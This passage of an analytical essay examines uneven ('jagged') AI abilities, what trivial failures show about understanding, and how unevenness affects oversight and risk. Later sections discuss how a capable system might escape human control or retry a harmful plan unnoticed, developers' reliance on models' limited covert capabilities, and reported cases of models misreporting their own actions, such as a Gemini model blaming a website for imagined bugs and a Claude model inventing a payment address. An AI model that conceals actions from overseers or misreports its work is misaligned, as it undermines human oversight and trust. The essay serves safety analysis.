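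Besides answers that are hard to check, Toner gives three reasons why the unevenness might persist. First, some tasks depend on context that can't be put into text. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown University has to know which guidance is out of date, whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. Second, an AI system used by an online shop or an army faces people trying to trick it, while one used by a scientist doesn't. Third, some work is physical, even in jobs that look purely mental. Toner doubts that an AI system could advise a chemist over video as well as a senior scientist who has spent decades building and repairing equipment.

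These three are good reasons to expect AI to remain more useful in some jobs than in others, but weaker reasons to expect its abilities to be uneven. A brilliant new employee at Georgetown wouldn't know who to call either, and would learn by working there. If AI systems could spend months in an office and remember what happened, much of this obstacle might disappear without any change in their reasoning.

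Those who expect the unevenness to disappear often argue, in Toner's summary, that once AI can do AI research, it can fix whatever it is still bad at. The system would have to find a weakness, create training material for it, train a new version and check that the weakness had gone. Parts of this already work. *SABRE*, for example, finds failures automatically. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but concede that it might be limited to the present stage of AI, and that a sufficiently advanced system could improve its own learning until no relative weakness remained.

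They add that this might be true "by definition", which is a reason for caution. If a system counts as sufficiently advanced only once it can remove all its weaknesses, the prediction can't fail, but we also can't use it to estimate when such a system will exist. The checking step is the hardest part of the argument. An AI researcher can tell whether a new model counts lines correctly, but has more trouble telling whether it has good judgement about a ten-year strategy. A research system with poor judgement might not detect the weakness at all.

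The argument also depends on AI becoming good at research before it becomes good at everything else, which would itself be an uneven profile. Coey imagines a system that could repeat Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what physicists knew in 1904, but would still be worse than the best human at selling business software. Such a system might close the gap within weeks if somebody could define and measure good selling. Faster research would help much less if the system had to learn from real customers who take a year to decide.

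## Does a trivial failure show that general understanding is missing?

When a chatbot advises someone to walk to the car wash, many people conclude that it doesn't understand what a car wash is. Some go further and conclude that it doesn't really understand anything, whatever theorems it can prove. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who understands a concept can deal with easy cases of it.
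2. This system failed an easy case.
3. So this system does not understand the concept.
4. A system that lacks such a simple concept has no general understanding, and its successes must have some other explanation.

People who understand a concept don't always get easy cases right. About half of the MIT students who took Shane Frederick's three problems missed at least one, and nobody doubts that they understand subtraction. It is more plausible that people who understand a concept usually get the easy cases right. A single failure is then only evidence that understanding is missing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often people who do understand also fail.

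It can also be unclear whether someone has failed the easy case at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about another person's false belief because she doesn't understand the question's wording. She may still understand that people can hold false beliefs.

A trivial failure is harder to interpret in an AI than in a person. We don't know how often a system that understood a concept would still make mistakes with it, and a question that looks like a single easy step to us may contain another step that is hard for a model.

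### Why failures seem so revealing

In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell bases her argument on how strange the models' errors are as much as on how many they make. Her examples include sensitivity to wording and confident summaries of books that don't exist. She concludes that any internal models of the world these systems may have "are not like ours". This is a more cautious claim than saying that they understand nothing. An error that no person would make suggests that a system reaches its answers in a different way, but that way might still involve understanding.

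In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. This distinction could explain how a system can be highly skilled at some tasks and helpless at others. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and whatever enabled them to learn chess would help them learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability, because its developers can give it skill by building in knowledge of the game or by supplying almost unlimited training data. A language model's trivial failure might likewise be a sign that its impressive skills came from an enormous amount of practice.

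But Chollet's distinction between skill at a task and the ability to learn also weakens the inference from failure. A very quick learner who has never seen a chessboard will lose to a mediocre player, so a system's lack of skill at a task doesn't show that it learns badly. We would also need to know how much practice the system needs to improve.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test general intelligence, and in 2026 the best models went from failing the third version to completing it within months. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. If so, neither the early failures nor the later successes were a good guide to general intelligence.

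### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by arguing that we can trust an exam, which contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions on a subject, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, and a well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

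The table shows how four ways of understanding "haiku" would classify three poems. The last row shows an invented misunderstanding that no person is likely to have.

| What counts as a haiku | Poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Four-line poem about the moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No | No |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No |
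| Any poem of three lines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, or any poem about the moon | Yes | No | Yes |

If everyone has either the correct view or one of the two ordinary mistakes, the poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a complete test, because only people with the correct view reject it. A system with the moon rule would also reject it and pass, but would go wrong elsewhere.

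Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of questions that works like this for people a keystone. In their notation, an interpretation f gives 1 to anything it counts as a correct use of the concept and 0 to anything else. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of all the interpretations that people can have. A set of questions S can serve as a keystone if, for every f in F:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

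A system has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in S correctly but its f differs from f* somewhere outside S. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

To measure how common this is, the researchers used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task:

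| Task | Published potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The 0.55 is twice the models' actual error rate on that task, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the rate so that guessing would give 1. The models judged nearly three quarters of the examples correctly, but they still made a lot of mistakes for systems that had just given the right definition. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

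The study reports no human scores on these tasks, which is an important gap. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but some of the tasks leave room for disagreement. For instance, the examples of psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably differ about which bias a post shows. Students who could define all 32 concepts would surely make some mistakes too, and without their scores we can't tell how many of the models' errors are unique to AI.

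A definition may also be too easy a test, since a student can memorise one. The researchers therefore simulated stricter tests, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly, and then checked whether it could get ten more right. The stricter tests helped only modestly. But even someone who understood a concept would get all ten right only about 60% of the time if they slipped on 5% of questions (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

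Finally, the researchers had nine models check their own work in two ways. In the first, each model produced an example and later judged whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2%. In the second, the models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers. Here o3-mini did worse, with marks that were not what they should have been in 33% of cases, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Across the nine models, the two measures correlate at about −0.5. With so few models this could be chance, but it gives no reason to think that both measures detect the same lack of understanding.

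The idea of a keystone explains why a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence than the same answer from a person, but it also weakens the evidence from failures. A person who accepts one poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables probably has the wrong rule and will get many other haikus wrong. A system with the moon rule would make an absurd mistake about one poem and classify nearly all the others correctly. If AI misunderstandings can be that odd, a single error is weak evidence about the system's other answers.

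### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one bizarre error does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. They say that this inference makes sense only if all minds lie on a single line from less to more intelligent, so that an error far below the ordinary human level would show that the whole system was far below it. They instead define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are so many kinds of goal and environment that any single score depends on arbitrary choices about how much each should count. On this view, a bizarre error shows only that the system has a blind spot.

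People also make basic errors, such as seeing the two Müller-Lyer lines as unequal when they are the same length. A being with a different visual system might find this ridiculous, but we don't treat optical illusions as evidence against human intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and they acknowledge that these terms describe only similarity to us. A system can be familiar in its behavior without being familiar in its internal processes. We should expect such a system to succeed at many of the same tasks as people but fail at different ones.

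People who think a trivial failure shows that understanding is missing often cite altered pictures that make a computer mistake a vase for a cat. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers that make such errors to a Potemkin village, ten years before Mancoridis and colleagues used the same metaphor. But in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. A classifier may therefore have learned a lot about what cats look like while relying on different clues from the ones people use.

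Susan Schneider (2024) reaches a similar position in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* by separating two meanings of general intelligence. She uses "strict AGI" for a system that matches a normal person's abilities across cognitive tasks. In a looser sense, dogs and octopuses are general intelligences too, because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. Schneider thinks chatbots already qualify in the looser sense.

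Schneider calls AI models "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with significant deficits, such as inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear. People have characteristic deficits too, including a working memory that holds only about three to seven items. Schneider also thinks AI may never go through a stage of strict AGI, because developers who fixed the deficits would have no reason to reduce the extreme abilities.

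These arguments are convincing against the claim that one failure rules out general intelligence, but weaker against the claim that a system lacks a particular ability. An optical illusion shows that people judge length badly under certain conditions, and the car-wash error shows that something is wrong with how a model plans an errand.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel may also underestimate how much we can learn from one kind of result about others. A single score loses the most information when abilities are only weakly related, but Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between AI benchmarks. With that correlation, models that score 1 standard deviation below the mean on one benchmark will, on average, score about 0.73 standard deviations below it on another. So a poor result on a whole test is some evidence of a wider weakness. A single wrong answer is much weaker evidence because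 it has little effect on the score.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in 1965. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that we should apply the same distinction between performance and competence to machines. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But in experiments they stare longer at an unsupported, floating object than at a supported one, as though it surprised them. They apparently know about falling and drop toys because they can't control their hands very well.

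A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach sign language to one, named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn it is much better evidence than chimpanzees' inability to speak that they lack our capacity for language.

Some machine errors look less strange when people are given a similarly restricted task. Image classifiers labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, with high confidence. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer that the picture showed nothing in particular. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from a few of the same labels, people picked the classifier's label more often than chance would predict.

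Critics also tend to compare a machine's worst answers with an ideal person's best ones. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation".

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes several ways a language model can have a competence and still fail. For example, the form of the question can cause the failure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models knew that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked to pick the better sentence by number than when the researchers checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

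Too little computation can also cause a failure. One experimental model had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone needed larger jars for their glow sticks. With only a few steps of internal processing it favoured the wrong answer, "jars", but with more steps it favoured "glow sticks". Sometimes a network has learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but still fails because answers it memorised earlier interfere.

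Research on grammar shows how much such details can matter. In a sentence such as "The dogs that the boy beside the gate feeds are hungry", "feeds" has to agree with "boy". Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a 2022 study in which models were almost perfect on shorter sentences of this type but fell below chance when three extra words, like "beside the gate", separated the noun from its verb. People did better, but only they had received instructions. When Andrew Lampinen gave two other models two example sentences, the smaller one did at least as well as people and the larger one did better than people on almost every type of sentence. Lampinen's models were also much bigger than the earlier ones, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement.

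A determined defender of AI could blame every failure on something other than a lack of competence. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell which failures do reflect a lack of competence. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as working out how IJK should change if ABC changes to ABD. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool.

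People also have to keep track of positions in these puzzles, but Millière and Rathkopf point out that people can look back at the alphabet on the page. They suggest deciding such cases by finding out whether the part of the system that caused the failure also helps explain its successes. If a model doesn't use its counting mechanism to solve ordinary analogies, a counting failure doesn't show that it can't reason by analogy. Researchers would have to look inside the model to check this.

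### Why one success proves little too

If we excuse failures in this way, we also have to be stricter about successes. Mitchell describes a neural network that was very accurate at telling cancerous skin lesions from harmless ones, but it relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in photographs of cancerous lesions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly conclude that a high IQ score can't establish that a model has the broad abilities we would expect of a person with that score.

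Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a February 2026 dispute about this. In a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that AI already has general intelligence. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do, without looking inside their heads, and they want us to judge AI the same way. They think that no single test is conclusive, but that the evidence taken together supports their conclusion.

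The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour is better evidence of understanding in people than in AI, because we know that a human brain produces it. In principle, a table listing a reply to every possible message could hold a conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

Maudlin is right that what we know about a system affects how much its answers can show, but a system doesn't have to work as we do to be competent. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike ours can't be real competence. A model that had learned a general method of addition would be able to add, even if no person added that way, whereas one that had memorised a huge table of sums wouldn't, because it would fail on any sum not in the table.

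Background knowledge of this kind affects how we interpret both successes and failures. The figures below are invented and start from a 50% chance, before the test, that the person or system understands the concept.

| | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing an easy case despite understanding | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of failing it without understanding | 90% | 60% |
| After one failure, probability that understanding is missing | 95% | 67% |
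| After one success, probability that understanding is present | 90% | 64% |

An AI system can fail a question it understands because of obstacles such as an awkward answer format, and it can pass one it doesn't understand if it has memorised the answer. Both happen more often than they do with people, so a pass or a failure is much weaker evidence about an AI system's understanding than about a person's.

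Several failures can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if they have different causes. With the figures in the table, each failure doubles the odds that understanding is missing, so five independent failures would raise the probability to about 97%. If the same awkward format caused all five, the last four would add almost no evidence.

### What a dissociation shows in a patient

Neuropsychologists use gaps in a person's abilities to infer how the mind is organized. They took J.B.R.'s case, along with those of patients who had the opposite problem, as evidence that knowledge of living things and knowledge of objects depend on at least partly separate components. His successes are as important to this inference as his failures, because they show how much can still work when one component is damaged. Nobody concluded from his ignorance of parrots that he had no general understanding.

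The inference depends on assumptions about people. Some of the main ones, which the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out in 1986, are that healthy minds share the same basic organisation and that an injury damages parts of it without creating new ones. If they hold, what a patient can still do tells us something about how everyone's mind works.

Neither assumption clearly applies to a language model that gives a silly answer. The model has no injury and no earlier, healthy version to compare it with. It may do better on one task than another only because it had much more training on that task. If a student speaks French but no German, we don't conclude that the two languages depend on different parts of the brain. Models with different designs may also be organised differently, so a gap in one may not be evidence about the others.

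Millière and Rathkopf add that we usually explain human failures as one partly separate faculty interfering with another, and that language models presumably don't have faculties in that sense. Han and colleagues disrupted neurons directly in experiments that suggest some models do have loosely separable groups of them. But that method is much more like studying an injury than noticing a wrong answer.

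A more modest lesson from patients does apply to AI models, which is that abilities we usually find together can exist separately. Lappin discusses work by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, who distinguish knowing the rules and patterns of a language from being able to use it to reason about the world. They argue that people use distinct brain mechanisms for these and that language models are far better at the rules than at the reasoning. So a model's fluency is weak evidence that it reasons well, and its bad reasoning doesn't show that it knows nothing about language.

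### When a failure does count

A failure is good evidence that a system lacks a concept if it persists when researchers remove the task's other demands, recurs across different wordings and examples, and appears across the concept's various uses. GPT-5's errors on the box test, for instance, mostly disappeared when the model received the same information as text, so they don't show that it can't keep track of a game.

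Firestone gives an example that comes close to meeting these conditions. In 2018, Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, while the best network was not clearly above chance after a million.

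This failure is hard to explain by anything other than a lack of understanding. The networks could judge other relations in similar pictures, only had to choose between two answers, and had plenty of training. Even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. Firestone reasonably concludes that these networks differed deeply from people, though the conclusion applies only to that type of network.

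The car-wash error meets some of the conditions. It recurred in many models at different distances, and Wu and colleagues found similar errors with very different traps. But it doesn't extend to other uses of the concept. Some models stated that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking, and hints often removed the error. The error is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know what a car wash is.

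Such a failure is much better evidence about a model's planning than about its knowledge. In a test of whether a model knows what a car wash is, noticing the problem without help can be treated as a separate demand, so a hint makes the test fairer. But if the claim is that the model can plan an errand, noticing the problem is most of the task, and a hint gives the answer away. People who disagree about whether such failures reveal a lack of understanding are often talking about different abilities.

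Even a failure that met every condition would concern only one concept. To show that a system lacks general understanding, researchers would need to find such failures across many unrelated concepts, including some in the areas where it seems strongest. Mancoridis and colleagues made a good start by testing 32 concepts, but someone would have to repeat the study with current models and give the same tasks to people.

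## When is a trivial failure a reason for alarm?

A trivial failure can do harm whether or not the system understands the concept. Bad advice about a medicine can hurt someone who follows it, even if the model would have corrected itself after a hint. The harm depends on what the mistake affects and whether anyone catches it in time, and unevenness can make mistakes harder to catch.

Suppose two assistants each do 100 tasks a week and get 10 wrong, and their manager has time to check 20. The first assistant's mistakes are all among the 20 tasks that look hardest, so the manager checks those and finds every one. The second assistant's mistakes could be anywhere, so checking any 20 tasks finds two of them on average and misses eight. The assistants have the same average ability, and the second does more harm only because the manager doesn't know where to look. If the second assistant's mistakes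 all turned out to involve dates, the manager could largely solve the problem by checking the tasks with dates in them.

### Misjudging where a system will fail

The 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, which introduced the term "jagged technological frontier", showed how harmful this can be. The 758 participants, all consultants at Boston Consulting Group, worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

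About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction, though the gap between the two AI groups could be chance. Graders still rated the AI users' recommendations as better written, even when they were wrong.

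Because the researchers designed the brand task to make GPT-4 fail, the experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are at work. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The more lasting result is that skilled people, working in their own field, did not notice which task the AI was bad at.

A later experiment found a similar misjudgement. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and allowed AI on a random half. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The programmers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because they made it after doing the work.

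*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people form such expectations. Each person in the survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

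For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they seemed to reason as they would about another person. A program trained on the survey predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to an easy question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This makes sense with people, because someone who can't answer the easy question will rarely manage the hard one. With a jagged model, the same reasoning can lead people to expect too much or too little. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match. People who saw that answer became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem,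 but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues also show that a better model can be worse to use. A user might have 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. One model can do only the arithmetic. Another can also do the multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus. If the user correctly sees the first model as a calculator, they give it only the arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. If they assume that the second model can do all mathematics, they give it all 300 questions and 100 of the answers are wrong.

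Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' results:

score for one question = b if the model was right, or α × (1 − b) if it was wrong

Here b is how likely people thought the model was to be right, and α is the weight given to misplaced trust. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when α was 1, which represents a user who relies on a model when its chance of being right is above 50%. When α was 99, for a user who insists on 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

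But the difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that, on those questions, people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering correctly and Alpaca about 61%. The beliefs also came from the trained program, not directly from people, and the scores used only 500 pairs of questions, so the ranking could be due to chance.

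The scores are better evidence that people learned almost nothing about where GPT-4 would fail from seeing one answer. Suppose GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right and someone gave it a 62% chance on every question without reading any of them. That person would score 0.62 × 0.75 + 0.38 × 0.25 = 0.56 when α is 1, almost the same as the 0.569 in the study. Regular users see far more than one answer, but so had the programmers in Becker's experiment, and they still misjudged their tools.

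### Failures that come without warning

People wouldn't need to predict a model's failures if the model warned them. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model could decline a task it is bad at and recommend another model, or do the task and explain why the user should get a second opinion. Both work only if the model can identify the tasks it is bad at.

Models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer to a factual question instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. It calculates the rate only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for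 Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because the rate leaves out every question that the model got right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest, then:

share of its answers that are wrong = (1 − k)g / (k + (1 − k)g)

The table applies this to the four published rates, on the invented assumption that every model knows 60 answers out of 100.

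| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Declined | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 | 3% |

If both models could answer the same number of questions correctly, a user would have to doubt more than a quarter of Astra's answers but very few of Argon's. Astra would need to be able to answer about 96 of the 100 questions correctly to be as trustworthy as Argon is with 60. A user who can't check the answers may therefore be safer with a model that can answer fewer questions but indicates when it can't answer one.

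People guess too. In a survey that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, about a third of people gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. People's confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether they are right, either. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977) asked people for the odds that their answers to general knowledge questions were right. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right only 81 to 88% of the time.

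These figures can't be compared directly with the models' rates, because the questions were different and the people in the 1977 study had to choose an answer. But they make it hard to argue that only AI models guess. The models range from one that almost never guesses to one that guesses more than half the time, and the third of people who gave views on the invented law fall well within that range.

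A model can also misjudge its own actions. In a public experiment that Toner describes, a Gemini model ran an online T-shirt shop and then wrote a blog post about the bugs it had found, including a publish button that didn't respond. All but one of the bugs were imaginary, because Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place and blaming the website. Similarly, people with Anton syndrome, a rare condition, have lost their sight through brain damage but insist that they can see, and may blame poor lighting when they bump into things. In another experiment from 2025, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's office and sometimes told customers to send payments to an address it had made up. Not knowing the address would have been a minor problem if Claude had said so.

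A low guessing rate does not prevent the car-wash error, because the models that recommended walking to the car wash were not missing a fact. A model could admit ignorance every time it lacked a fact and still give bad advice with confidence.

### Skill without common sense

Unevenness can also make a system more or less dangerous in itself, however well people understand it. Morris and colleagues describe both possibilities.

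The "Golem Problem" is named after the clay giant of Jewish legend that follows its orders too literally. A system might be far better than any person at coding or science but have little sense of context. It could then pursue a narrow goal very effectively without anticipating the consequences. A weak system with equally poor judgement would do less damage, because it would get less done. The risk comes from combining strong abilities with poor judgement, and similar combinations could help people who want to do harm. Coey's example is a model that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging a user's moral intent.

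A very uneven system may be unable to carry out a complicated plan alone. It would depend on people for the parts it is bad at, and they could notice what it was doing. Morris and colleagues think such a system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than one with no weak points. They add that a catastrophic act such as a biological attack rarely relies on a single skill. An improvement in a model's weakest abilities may therefore be a warning sign, even though people frustrated by its silly mistakes would see it as progress.

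The jaggedness index can't distinguish these cases. A brilliant programmer with poor judgement and a wise adviser who can't program could have the same index. Morris and colleagues present both arguments as hypotheses and call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

The argument from dependence can be made more precise with a simple model that Coey uses. If a plan has n steps and all of them must succeed, then:

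chance of completing the plan = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the chance of completing one step. Suppose an AI system succeeds 99.9% of the time on nine steps and 20% of the time on the tenth. It will complete the plan about 20% of the time. If the weak step improves to 95%, the figure jumps to 94%, although the system's average success per step has only gone from 92% to 99%. A single gap can hold back a very capable system, but the protection can disappear quickly when that gap closes.

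Even while the gap lasts, it doesn't always protect us. If the system can try the whole plan ten times without anyone noticing, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A person can also supply the missing step. A supervisor might object to doing so, but someone who wants the plan to succeed would not. Dependence on people is therefore a better safeguard against an AI system acting alone than against someone misusing it.

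### Relying on what a system cannot do

Developers already use limits on their models' abilities as part of the case that those models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that is, to be very good at doing harm unnoticed. The company rated the risk low.

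Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

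Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. These limits make the review weak evidence that the risk was low, but they do little to undermine its criticisms, which Anthropic had an incentive to dispute.

These limits look much like jaggedness. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the risk report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Misreading instructions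 is a defect to customers, but it is also reassuring evidence that the model can't do a researcher's job alone.

This kind of reassurance lasts only as long as the weakness does, and the ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a weakness can disappear within months. Anthropic itself lists in its report the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

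It is also uncertain whether anyone would notice in time. METR's 38 tasks were too few and too easy to show the upper limit of what Mythos 5 could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research were also getting harder to measure. A safety argument that depends on a gap needs regular tests of that gap that are hard enough for the model to fail.

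### Which failures should worry an overseer?

Anyone responsible for what an AI system does can safely ignore many absurd failures. A model searching for a mathematical proof can make thousands of silly mistakes without harm if a program checks every step, since one correct proof is enough. Miscounting the letters in a word is also harmless in a draft that somebody will read anyway. Coey contrasts the proof search with a chatbot that talks to vulnerable people, where a single conversation could do terrible harm.

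A trivial failure is a reason for alarm when it looks like good work and the damage is hard to undo. For example, when consultants using GPT-4 made wrong recommendations, graders still rated them as better written than work done without AI. Asking a second model to check the first may not help much, since models often share weaknesses. The failure is worse if it affects an ability that makes the system controllable, such as following subtle instructions or recognising when it doesn't know something.

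A trivial failure is also weak evidence that a system is too stupid to be dangerous. Coey points out that by the time a very jagged system's worst abilities match ours, its average and best abilities will be far beyond ours. Someone who waits for trivial failures to stop before taking the risks seriously will therefore start too late.

A trivial failure is alarming mostly because it is unpredictable, rather than because it shows a difference in kind from human abilities. A pocket calculator does perfect arithmetic and nothing else, a profile no person has ever had, but nobody finds it alarming because everyone knows what it can't do. J.B.R.'s profile was human, but relying on him to look after animals would have been dangerous until somebody discovered that he couldn't recognise them.

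A difference in kind would still matter indirectly, because it would make our usual ways of predicting failure less reliable. A driving examiner watches someone for well under an hour and then trusts them with situations that never came up in the test. That works because the examiner knows which driving skills usually occur together in people. If an AI system's skills don't occur in the same combinations, much more of the evidence has to come from testing the system itself. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an overseer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The trials would also have to resemble real use closely, since even unrelated text in a prompt can change a model's answers. A new model would need new trials, unless its developer could show that it fails in the same cases as the old one.
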